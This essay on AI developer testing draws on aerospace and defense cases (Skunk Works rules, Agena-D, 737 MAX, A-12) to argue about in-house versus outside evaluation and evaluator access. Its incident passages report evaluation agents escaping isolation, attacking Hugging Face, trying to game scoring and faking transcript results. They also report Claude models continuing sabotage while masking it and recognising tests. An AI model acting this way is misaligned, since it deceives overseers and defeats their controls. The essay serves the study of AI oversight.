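Anthropic handled a larger change more openly in the same month. Its earlier safety policies had committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company's main justification was that the danger depends on what every developer does, so one that slowed down alone would fall behind. Semafor reported that an executive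 said it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead."

Anthropic published the new policy with a version number and an explanation, so readers could see what had happened. The policy's changelog goes back to 2023, and by July the policy had reached version 3.4. This is good version control and much clearer than a note about ambiguous wording.

But Anthropic replaced the standard, whereas Johnson left the military's standards in place and listed the ones he would not meet, which kept the gap visible. Once a developer has deleted a pledge, later models can comply fully with the new policy, and the developer has no departure to report in their system cards.

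Anthropic could instead have left the pledge in place and declared an exception to it for as long as its competitors refused to pause. If the exception had expired every six months, Anthropic would have had to explain publicly, twice a year, why it was still not honoring the pledge.

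## Inspection and in-house testing

A developer can declare only the weaknesses it knows about, and it has to find the others by testing. Johnson wanted the builders to do much of this testing themselves, starting with the first flights (rule 9), without duplicate inspections (rule 8).

Johnson limited both rules in ways that a developer could easily overlook when citing them as reasons to keep outside evaluators away from its models. In Lockheed Martin's text, the Air Force and the Navy had already approved the inspection system in rule 8, so outsiders had examined the method even if they no longer examined every part. Rule 9 covers only "the initial stages" of testing, so it doesn't rule out later tests by others.

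### What designers learn from test flights

Johnson argued for rule 9 by saying that a contractor who doesn't fly his own aircraft "rapidly loses his competency to design other vehicles." On the Electra, he worked on the aerodynamics, stresses and weight himself, then became the flight test engineer, so he found out how well his calculations matched the aircraft's behavior in flight. When the ailerons (the hinged surfaces that roll an airplane) buzzed on the XP-80, his team fixed the problem with shock absorbers. A designer who reads about such a fault in another company's report can still fix it, but learns less.

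A commentary from NATO's Science and Technology Organization calls this rule "critical" when the technology is new, as it certainly is with AI models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks, which the company let some of its own staff use. The staff ran into new kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. An outside evaluator with a few weeks and a fixed list of questions would probably have missed those failures too.

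Rule 9 applies as written to an AI developer's early tests, because a safety team that hired outsiders to do all its testing would soon be building safeguards against attacks it had only read about. The people who train a model should test it first, and the safety team should start soon afterward, while the model is still easy to change.

### 1,206 inspectors and the thirteenth launch

The Agena-D, a rocket stage that carried American spy satellites into orbit, is the most striking case for rule 8. In an account that Good Science Project quotes, Johnson says Lockheed sent him to its missile and space company to rescue the project. At the time, the vehicle's reliability was 13.6 percent, and 1,206 people worked in quality control, which he wrote "was enough people to design and build the thing."

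One supplier, Baird Atomic, had 35 people building the horizon sensor, while Lockheed had 40 people inspecting, coordinating and reporting on their work. Johnson telephoned Walter Baird, whom he knew from earlier projects, and Baird agreed to take back responsibility for the quality of his product.

Johnson set up a small Skunk Works under Fred O'Green, the project's design engineer, and cut the quality staff to 69. The engineers made 350 drawings instead of the 3,900 planned, and finished in nine months instead of eighteen. Johnson estimated that the government saved at least $50 million. Rich wrote that the first twelve test firings had all failed and that, "coincidentally or not, the thirteenth test shot was a success."

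Part of this is easy to believe, because when inspectors outnumber builders, a builder can assume that somebody else will catch a bad part, and an inspector who finds one still has to get the builder to fix it. Giving Baird the responsibility assigned finding and fixing bad parts to the same person.

Rich was right to hedge, because the dates don't fit. The thirteenth shot was Discoverer 13, which flew on August 10, 1960, on an earlier model, the Agena-A, according to doc.surf's *Discoverer 13*. The launch records in *Thor Agena D* date the Agena-D's first flight on a Thor booster to June 28, 1962. Johnson may have reorganized the project before the D model existed, or he and Rich may have been describing different events, so it isn't clear that the cut to 69 inspectors came before the thirteenth launch.

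The earlier flights had also failed for reasons that had little to do with Agena inspectors. *Lockheed WS-117L* lists exploding boosters, faulty cameras and film, and capsules lost on the way down, as well as trouble with the Agena itself. Discoverer 13 was a diagnostic flight with no camera, so less could go wrong.

Someone could also use the same launch to argue for more testing, because it followed a great deal of extra checking. NRO (1960), a June progress report in the files of the US spy satellite agency, describes "exhaustive component testing" of the recovery system after the earlier losses. Engineers had already replaced the system that ruined Discoverer 11.

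Even without these complications, one success would be weak evidence, because a vehicle that works 13.6 percent of the time has about a one-in-seven chance of succeeding on its next launch even if nobody changes anything. Johnson also changed the manager, the drawings and the suppliers' responsibilities at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the smaller inspection staff contributed.

The Agena-D later did well, with three failures in 22 launches on the Thor booster. The case supports a modest version of rule 8: a large inspection staff doesn't guarantee quality, and a project can probably cut much of that staff if the builders take responsibility for their own work.

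### When a second test is worth having

The value of a second test depends on which flaws it can find that the first can't. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 models, of which 100 have a serious flaw. Its test misses 20 percent of flawed models and never flags a sound one. All 900 sound models pass, and so do 20 flawed ones. A model that passes therefore has a 20 in 920 chance of being flawed, or about 2.2 percent, down from 10 percent before the test.

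If a second, independent test is equally good, it misses 20 percent of those 20, which leaves four flawed models. The chance that a model is flawed after passing both tests is then 4 in 904, or about 0.4 percent. But if the second test misses exactly the same flaws as the first, all 20 pass again and the chance stays at 2.2 percent.

Most real tests fall somewhere in between. If the second test misses a share *m* of the flaws that got past the first, the remaining risk is 0.02*m* / (0.9 + 0.02*m*):

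| Second test | Flawed models that pass everything | Chance that a model that passed is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2.2% |
| Identical blind spots (*m* = 1) | 20 | 2.2% |
| Catches half of what the first test missed (*m* = 0.5) | 10 | 1.1% |
| Independent and equally good (*m* = 0.2) | 4 | 0.4% |

An evaluator who catches only half of all flaws, but uses a different method from the developer's, can be more useful than one who repeats the developer's own test perfectly. Johnson was right to complain about duplicate inspection, but his complaint shouldn't be extended to evaluators who test in a different way.

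The example leaves out some complications. Tests sometimes miss a flaw by chance, and repeating the same test helps with that. Tests also raise false alarms. If each of two independent tests wrongly flagged 5 percent of sound models, the developer would have to investigate about 88 of them, compared with 45 for a single test. For a minor update with only a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, one passed test already reduces the risk to about 0.2 percent, so a second test would add little.

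### How defense law divides the testing

American weapons go through developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its specifications, and the contractor's engineers take part because they have to fix whatever fails. In operational testing, ordinary military users try the system under realistic combat conditions, and the law mostly excludes the contractor.

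*Title 10* of the U.S. Code bars a contractor's employees from helping conduct the operational test of its major weapon, unless the military also plans to have the contractor's employees operate or maintain the weapon in combat. A company that helped develop the weapon may not help decide what data to collect or how to judge performance. Studying documents or running computer simulations doesn't count as an operational test unless someone also tries the actual weapon.

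The person in charge is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The president can remove the Director but must give Congress the reasons, according to PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. The Director approves the test plan and its funding in writing, then reports on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is fit for combat. The Pentagon can't decide to begin full production until Congress has received that report. Congress gets exactly the same report as the secretary of defense, who may add comments but can't edit it.

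This arrangement is compatible with rule 9, because the contractor still flies early and often and keeps its skills, while somebody else judges the finished product. The law makes sense even if the contractor is honest. A company that has spent years on a design will naturally test for the failures it thought of while designing it, so its tests are likely to miss any failures it overlooked then.

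### The Pentagon's testing office since 2025

The Director still has these powers but has lost most of the people needed to use them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The office had 106 civilians at the time and was authorized to employ 126. The 30 who remain are 24 percent of the authorized number, just inside the range that Johnson recommended in rule 3.

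Hegseth's reasoning also resembled rule 8. He wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office, and he expected to save $300 million a year, as Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the congressional auditors at GAO, reports that the number of weapons programs the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programs had ended or merged, but the office dropped others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. The remaining officers told GAO that they had more programs to cover, sometimes in fields they didn't know. GAO's breakdown of civilian posts adds up to 45 by January 2026, so the office seems to have regained a few.

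Hegseth's order also ended the office's contract with the institute that stored its test data. For about two months, officers had trouble doing their work without access to the data, according to an August 2026 letter to Hegseth from lawmakers (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The letter also cites GAO's finding that the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs on a fast-track route for new weapons. GAO was concerned that the military services might be using that route to avoid operational tests.

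Outsiders can also now see less of the office's work. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July, and a month later was ending the public reports altogether.

The lawmakers strongly oppose the cuts and call them a "purge," but GAO's findings also suggest that Hegseth removed more than duplicate checks. An officer without expertise in electronic warfare can't replace a colleague who had it. Still, the officers warned of a risk without identifying a particular bad weapon. They feared that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls, which are hard to count because the tests that would have documented them are missing.

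Congress had tried to prevent this. The law requires the Director to have "sufficient professional staff," according to OpenJurist's *10 USC 139*, and Congress later required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office. By May 2026 the office had missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected its testing, as Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported. A developer could similarly weaken its outside evaluators by keeping its promise of an outside test but giving the evaluator too few people or too little time to find problems.

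### Boeing's delegated certification of the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of having a company's own employees also do the independent check. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that an airliner is safe, but the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's staff. On the MAX, people on Boeing's payroll examined the company's design on the FAA's behalf.

The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The airplane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. Late in development, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and let it move the horizontal stabilizer, part of the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees per activation, up from 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not sent the FAA a revised safety assessment, and that key FAA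 certification engineers didn't know about the change.

The airplane carried passengers for 17 months before the first crash. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, the pilots could not recover, and 346 people died.

In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of NASA and aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions, found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees acting for the FAA.

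The House transportation committee's September 2020 final report described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic." Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test.

Boeing's in-house testing worked, as Johnson would have expected, and found the danger six years before the first crash. The failure came afterward, because no one without a stake in the airplane's schedule both saw the result and had the power to act on it.

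Delegation had worked better for Baird's sensors, partly because a bad sensor would soon ruin a launch. The flaw in the MAX could stay hidden for thousands of flights until a sensor failed. Serious flaws in an AI model are more likely to stay hidden like this, so the MAX is the better guide for release decisions.

Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once per event, and the FAA let the airplane fly again in November 2020. A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires the FAA to approve the individual employees a manufacturer chooses for delegated work, and it penalizes managers who interfere with them. It also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS.

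Congress didn't abolish delegation, since the FAA would have needed a huge staff to replace it. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue them again in alternating weeks, while the FAA issued them in the other weeks. The FAA could then compare Boeing's work with its own, which makes this a more careful way to delegate than trusting the manufacturer.

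### The evaluation that got out

Test flights can kill people, which is one reason to fly prototypes over a desert, as the Skunk Works did with the U-2. The OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was less reliably contained. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the models ran with weaker safeguards than the company's public products because the purpose was to find out what the models could do.

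The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. About 1,200 of them communicated on a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the evaluation was scored so they could cheat on it.

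One cause was a defect in the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and METR found that some tasks were impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Rule 8 would leave the supplier to catch this kind of fault. If the evaluation's builders had confirmed that each task was solvable, fewer agents would have spent days looking for workarounds. METR notes, though, that this isn't always easy to confirm.

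OpenAI had also seen warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who responded didn't know about the message board. The security team made repairs and the evaluations resumed. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in, and on July 20, OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had tested enough to find the problem early, but the people who saw it and the people who could stop the evaluations had not pooled what they knew.

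Afterward, OpenAI ran its own investigation of the incident and also invited outside investigators. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. OpenAI had planned for two days, but the outsiders raised questions about how it had selected the data, so it invited them back and gave them a broader set.

OpenAI and the outside investigators both published reports on August 26. OpenAI's ran to 37 pages and the investigators' to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The reports overlapped only in part, so the investigators' report is an independent test of only some of what OpenAI's covers. The investigators studied mostly the week of July 7 to 13. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Redwood researcher Greenblatt lists what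 the agreement with OpenAI left out, including whether the safeguards had worked and how well OpenAI had investigated. OpenAI's is the only account of why nobody acted on the warnings in May.

Even for that week, the two reports partly relied on the same evidence. OpenAI supplied the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR analyzed, and both teams learned a lot from the agents' written reasoning. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded results of their own commands. The fakes METR saw were small tests and easy to notice. If a more skillful agent had falsified the transcripts thoroughly, both investigations could have made the same mistake.

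The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR has since called for developers to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI extended the monitoring.

### When in-house tests help outsiders

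An outside evaluator often can't interpret a result without help from the developer. A model might score badly on a dangerous task because it lacks the ability, because the evaluator set up the test poorly, or because the model is deliberately underperforming. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about such problems. The answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). METR also had an AI system review the model's reasoning, which caught many cases of cheating.

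In-house results can also save an evaluator from repeating work. If the safety team hands over every successful attack on its filter, including those it has since blocked, the evaluator can spend its time looking for new attacks or for variations that get past the fixes. Boeing's simulator test would have been very useful to the FAA in this way.

But the more an evaluator borrows from the developer, the more the two tests will miss the same flaws. An evaluator that uses the developer's questions, scoring instructions and automated grader mostly repeats the developer's test, so the remaining risk in the example stays close to 2.2 percent. Reading the in-house results too early can have a similar but milder effect, because the evaluator starts looking where the developer has already looked.

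An evaluator can reduce this problem by running its own tests before reading the safety team's results. With 80 hours to test a filter, for example, it could spend the first 40 on attacks of its own design, then read the team's complete results and spend the other 40 where the two sets of results disagree. The developer would answer questions and supply records throughout but, as in defense law, would have no say in what the evaluator measures. The evaluator would need enough access to do this work and a secure enough position to report an unwelcome result.

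The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers can test safeguards through internal safety teams, outside attackers, access for researchers, or rewards for reporting flaws. A developer could use only its internal team and still follow common industry practice. That may be enough for a small update to a model far from any danger threshold, because a second test would probably find little.

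In-house testing isn't enough for a model near a threshold. If the developer can release the model before the outside evaluator finishes, or if the evaluator only reviews a summary of the safety team's work, in-house testing has replaced outside testing. The Pentagon's rule is a good one to copy. Applied to AI, the evaluator would test the actual model, and the release decision would be made only after the people who can block it had read the evaluator's own report.

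Rule 8 therefore transfers only if the developer limits its cuts to duplicate checks. The safety team can stop redoing tests that the training team has done competently, and an auditor can spot-check those tests instead of rerunning them all. Before dropping an outside evaluation as a duplicate, the developer should be able to name the serious flaws each test has caught and show that the evaluator has found none that the developer's own team missed. With only a few releases to compare, it usually won't have enough evidence to do that.

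## Restricted access and secrecy

An outside evaluator can catch what a developer's own tests miss only if the developer gives it access. In Lockheed Martin's text, Rule 13 requires that outsiders' access to a project and its personnel be "strictly controlled by appropriate security measures." Johnson had good reason for this, because a Soviet engineer who knew how high the U-2 flew could have started designing a missile to reach it. In a letter to a federal commission on secrecy, Lockheed Martin Skunk Works said that ninety percent of its work was classified and complained that it had trouble getting people cleared for its programs.

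Johnson wanted outsiders' access "controlled" rather than refused, and he did not count his customers as outsiders. The few military and CIA officers who oversaw his projects had clearances and could ask what they liked. At an AI developer, the evaluators, auditors and regulators all come from outside, so the same rule could shut out the people who most resemble Johnson's customers.

Security keeps dangerous things away from people who would misuse them. For a developer, these are mainly a model's weights, working methods of defeating its safeguards, and hazardous answers such as instructions for making a virus more contagious. Secrecy toward overseers keeps information from people whose job is to check the developer. The same access restriction can do both, and a developer that dislikes scrutiny can sincerely believe it is only being careful. If a thief could do nothing with the information,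 the developer needs some other reason to hide it from an auditor.

### The F-117 review and Lockheed's missing papers

The government engineers whose inspection of the F-117 offended Rich were civil servants from Wright Field, an Air Force engineering center in Ohio. According to Good Science Project, Rich argued with the Air Force's program manager, Jack Twigg, that the visit should not happen, but he could not prevent it. The program stayed secret despite the inspection. The airplane first flew in 1981, and the Pentagon did not admit that it existed until November 1988.

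The inspectors found nothing wrong, so the F-117 may not have needed them. But they came from outside the Skunk Works and examined one of the most secret programs in the country without revealing it, and they gave the Air Force an opinion that didn't come from Rich.

In the mid-1980s, Lockheed lost track of papers from a secret program in Burbank that no independent inspectors visited. The Defense Investigative Service, a Pentagon agency, inspected most classified contracts about twice a year, but the military had "carved out" its most sensitive programs from these inspections. According to GAO's *Information Security* (1986), a count of about 40,000 secret and top secret items found 1,460 discrepancies, such as documents missing from their recorded locations. Employees had also signed forms saying they had witnessed the destruction of papers that still existed. GAO had agreed not to name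 the program, so its reports don't establish that the papers belonged to the Skunk Works, although the group was working on the F-117 at the time.

Lockheed's ordinary classified programs had much the same written procedures, and GAO's limited tests found their records in order. Security staff told GAO that they took extra precautions on these programs to give the inspectors no reason to write a bad report.

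In 1983, GAO recommended that the Defense Investigative Service also inspect the carved-out contracts. The Pentagon refused, partly because inspectors would add to the number of people with access. This refusal applied rule 13 to an overseer and left the Pentagon relying on a company that could not account for all of its secret papers.

Lockheed then did a more careful recount. GAO's *Information Security* (1987) reports 4,343 discrepancies in an inventory of about 59,000 documents. Lockheed described 586 of them as unresolved, while the Pentagon's representative at the plant put the number at 2,192. Most of the difference came from 1,461 documents that Lockheed considered resolved because the people responsible believed they had accidentally destroyed them. A letter from the U.S. House of Representatives (1987) reports that the 1986 investigation found over 1,500 documents missing or unaccounted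 for.

The missing inspections were one of several causes. Lockheed was not required to keep such records on these programs before 1980, and it had cut its document-control staff while the work grew. Neither Lockheed nor the Pentagon knew of any document that had reached an unauthorized person.

Northrop's B-2 bomber was also a special-access program, but the company and the Pentagon both inspected its records periodically. GAO auditors found in *Information Security*, their report on Northrop, that the records accurately showed the status of the company's classified documents, though they wanted better investigations of missing items.

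### The A-12 Avenger II

The A-12 was a stealthy attack plane for the Navy's aircraft carriers. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won the development contract in January 1988, with a price ceiling of about $4.8 billion. On April 26, 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney assured Congress the program was in good shape. On June 1, the contractors told the Navy they would exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb. Cheney canceled the program in January 1991, when the plane was at least $1 billion over budget, 8,000 pounds overweight and eighteen months late, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991).

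A Pentagon office under Gary Christle routinely checked large contracts for signs of trouble, but it could not check the A-12 contract. In *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026), Abba, who worked for Christle, blames the program's high classification. Christle's office finally got access on March 26, 1990. Within a day or two, he estimated that the contract would run at least $1 billion over its ceiling and at least a year late, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). He used monthly cost reports that the Navy had been sending to the defense secretary's office every quarter, while the analysts best able to interpret them had no access.

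Christle got access to the A-12 program too late to help much. He was new to it only because secrecy had kept him out, but John Betti, the Pentagon's head of weapons buying, considered him "a new kid on the block" and relied on assurances from the Navy and the contractors instead.

Secrecy was probably not the main cause of the failure. The Pentagon comptroller's staff had predicted a $500 million overrun six months earlier, but withdrew the prediction after Betti and the Navy's secretary disagreed with it. The Navy's own inquiry concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the problems if people had used them properly. It still recommended fixing any gaps in oversight that security rules had caused. Similarly, a developer could give an evaluator full access and then ignore the results, but without access the evaluator may have no results to report.

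The inspector general also found a smaller incident that is relevant to evaluators who work inside a developer's offices. In January 1990, Pentagon cost analysts visited General Dynamics' plant in Fort Worth. Before leaving, they had to give their notes to the company for a security review, and the company lost one set. It then concluded that the lost notes had contained nothing classified. The procedure seems to have followed the regulations, but the inspector general questioned any procedure that gave a contractor control over its overseers' work.

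Congress had even less information. According to GAO's *Navy A-12* (1990), the Pentagon's June 1990 status report on the program reached Congress on October 29, the day after it adjourned. Both houses had already passed the defense budget.

### A dangerous answer, an unreleased model and an argument

If a safety team finds that a model can give a novice accurate instructions for making a virus more contagious, nobody should publish those instructions. But the model's score, the threshold and the scoring method would not help a terrorist, and an auditor can check them without learning any virology.

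Checking whether the score is right is harder, because somebody has to read the answers and judge whether they would work. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests redacting such material or limiting it to evaluators with strong security. A developer could let two outside biologists read the answers in a secure room. If it lets no outsiders read them, it alone decides what counts as dangerous.

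Developers have good reasons not to tell the public what an unreleased model can do. If word got out that a model could break into widely used software, thieves would know which weights to steal, and competitors would learn what was possible. Most of these reasons no longer apply once the model is released, and they don't apply to a regulator that can keep a secret. California already requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Regulators need this information most when a model stays inside the company, because no customer can notice its faults.

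When two members of the safety team disagree about whether a model deliberately failed a test, they can argue more freely if they don't expect a regulator to read every message. That is a better reason for privacy than the risk of theft, because a thief could do very little with their argument once someone had removed any details of weak safeguards. The developer can keep the drafts and names private while giving the board committee and the auditor a short statement of each position and the evidence for it.

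Cheney would have benefited from such a statement. He had heard the billion-dollar estimate mentioned in a briefing on April 5. Twelve days later, Betti sent him a memorandum that gave the contractors' views but left out the conclusions of Betti's own staff.

### What each level of access lets an evaluator conclude

An evaluator's conclusions depend heavily on what the developer lets it see:

| What the evaluator gets | What it can conclude | What stays uncertain |
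|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model with its safeguards on | Whether the safeguards stop the attacks it tried | Whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability |
| A version without safeguards | Roughly how much the model could help someone who got past them | Whether the model held back |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether a low score seems to reflect inability, refusal or deliberate failure | Whether the written reasoning reflects what happens inside the model |
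| Its weights and internal activity, with permission to retrain it | Whether further training or internal probing brings out hidden abilities | How the developer uses the model |
| Staff and documents | Whether controls exist, and whether the people deciding on a release saw the evidence | Whether someone left something out |

Charnock and colleagues call access "black-box" when evaluators see only a model's inputs and outputs, even if the model has no safeguards and shows its reasoning. With "grey-box" access, evaluators can see some of the model's internal activity or retrain the model on their own data. "White-box" access gives them full access to the internals. Evaluators with deeper access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. They can also avoid some false alarms, because they have more ways to find out why the model gave a particular answer.

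Evaluators also need enough time. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. In that time, an evaluator can run the tests it already has, but it can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

Britain's AI Security Institute showed what an evaluator can learn from a model's reasoning. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, it tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with two older Claude models, in 297 scenarios where they acted as research agents inside an AI company. None of them sabotaged the research on its own initiative.

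The institute then gave each model a task in which an earlier agent had already begun the sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent, and Opus 4.7 in none. When the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview carried on, its own reasoning disagreed with its visible output in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. For example, it might reason about the sabotage and then present the work as harmless. An evaluator that could read only the output would have missed this mismatch.

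All of the models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when the institute asked them to. This seriously limits the tests, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it. Access to the models' internal activity might help an evaluator detect this, though the methods are still immature. Tests of the models alone also could not establish how Anthropic was using them or what it would do about the results, so an evaluator also needs access to the company's staff and documents.

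Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade audits on four levels according to how much an auditor has to take on trust. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now, and describe the lowest as the peak of current practice. So an audit in 2026 can reduce but not remove the need to trust a developer.

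### Who can insist on seeing a model

The European Commission has the strongest legal right of access. Since August 2026, it has had the power to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined for refusing access even if its model is safe.

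The Commission's powers over a model that a developer uses only for research are less clear. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. In October, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such testing.

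The Commission could answer that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. OpenAI could reply that it had planned a closed test. If the lawyers are right, a developer could keep its most dangerous model away from European regulators by not selling it. The question may soon matter. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as this month.

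Other outsiders have weaker rights. California's attorney general can subpoena records, but SB 53 gives the state no ongoing right to test a model. Britain's institute and private evaluators depend on agreements with developers for access. Developers that sign the EU's Code promise the Commission that they will give outside evaluators adequate access. Because the promise is made to the Commission, an evaluator that gets too little access can complain but can't enforce it.

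### Staff who talk to outsiders

The Lockheed investigation sped up because some employees told a House subcommittee they were worried about the company's document security. The Pentagon's representative at the Burbank plant had already asked for a prompt inventory, but Lockheed had assigned fewer than three full-time employees to it. After the subcommittee got involved, Lockheed assigned 25 to 30. In the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Data Loss Brings Halt in Lockheed Funds*, the subcommittee's chairman, John Dingell, faulted the Pentagon for learning of the breach from Congress, which was a little unfair to the representative who had already requested the inventory.

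On the A-12, by contrast, Christle refused to speak to the press, and Abba never knew him to go outside official channels. Abba admired this but thought Christle could have helped by speaking to a few careful reporters, with his superiors' approval. Because the warning stayed inside the Pentagon, Congress had only Cheney's assurance for the five weeks before the contractors admitted the overrun.

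AI developers have sometimes discouraged staff from talking. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI then said it would release former staff from those agreements.

California's SB 53 now forbids developers from punishing safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. It doesn't protect conversations with outside evaluators or reporters. In the EU, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can protect someone who goes public, but usually only if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

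A safety researcher who tells a visiting evaluator about a suppressed result may therefore have no clear protection in California. Rule 13 makes this worse because it restricts access to the project's people as well as its documents. A developer can fix much of the problem with a contract that names the evaluators and auditors staff may speak to without a manager present, and lists the few subjects that remain off limits, such as how the company protects its model weights.

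### The developer's reasons for keeping people out

Lockheed could search its cabinets for a missing paper, but a developer cannot recall a stolen model. Someone who copies the weights can remove the safeguards and run the model anywhere, indefinitely. Every evaluator adds an account to protect and a person whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or threaten. A small nonprofit is also unlikely to have security as good as the developer's.

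The deeper an evaluator's access to a model, the more harm a leak or misuse could do. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's words may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. If an evaluator's notes on how it defeated the safeguards leaked, criminals could use them to do the same. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Even honest evaluators who visit several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

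Privacy may also improve safety. A team that expects every alarming result to appear in the newspapers may stop running the tests most likely to produce one. A developer could therefore reasonably conclude that it will learn more and fix more problems if it keeps its results private.

These are strong reasons to protect weights and working attacks, but much weaker reasons to hide everything else. Suppose each employee with access to something has a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, each outside assessor is ten times as likely to leak it, and everyone acts independently. If 20 employees can copy the weights, the chance of a leak is about 0.2 percent a year, and giving eight assessors the same access raises it fivefold, to about 1 percent. But if 1,000 employees can already read the safety team's test records, the chance is about 9.5 percent, and adding eight assessors raises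 it only to about 10.2 percent.

Keeping inspectors out can also make a secret less safe, as it probably did in Burbank. Inspectors don't always need to know a secret to check how well it is protected. In 1987, GAO's auditors chose 235 of Lockheed's classified documents and accounted for all but three, even though Lockheed, at the Pentagon's request, had not given them the program information they needed to judge how sensitive the documents were. Without that information, GAO couldn't say how much damage the missing documents might do.

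### Controlled access in place of refusal

A developer can usually let an evaluator work without handing over the most dangerous material. The evaluator can study a model's internals by sending its code to the developer's servers and getting back the results, so the weights never leave. It can read hazardous answers on site, using an account that expires after the visit and a system that logs every file it opens. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The public could then get a redacted report, and the board and, in some cases, a regulator could get the full one.

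These measures take staff time, and a developer could use them to obstruct an evaluator, for example by opening a reading room for only two hours a week. The log of opened files could also show executives what an evaluator suspected, so the security staff who keep it should not share it with the people who want the release.

The evaluator's notes need protection too. The developer could keep them on site in a sealed store that it cannot open alone. A security officer could check whatever the evaluator wanted to take away and explain in writing why anything was held back. The original notes would stay in the store, so nobody could lose the only copy, as General Dynamics did.

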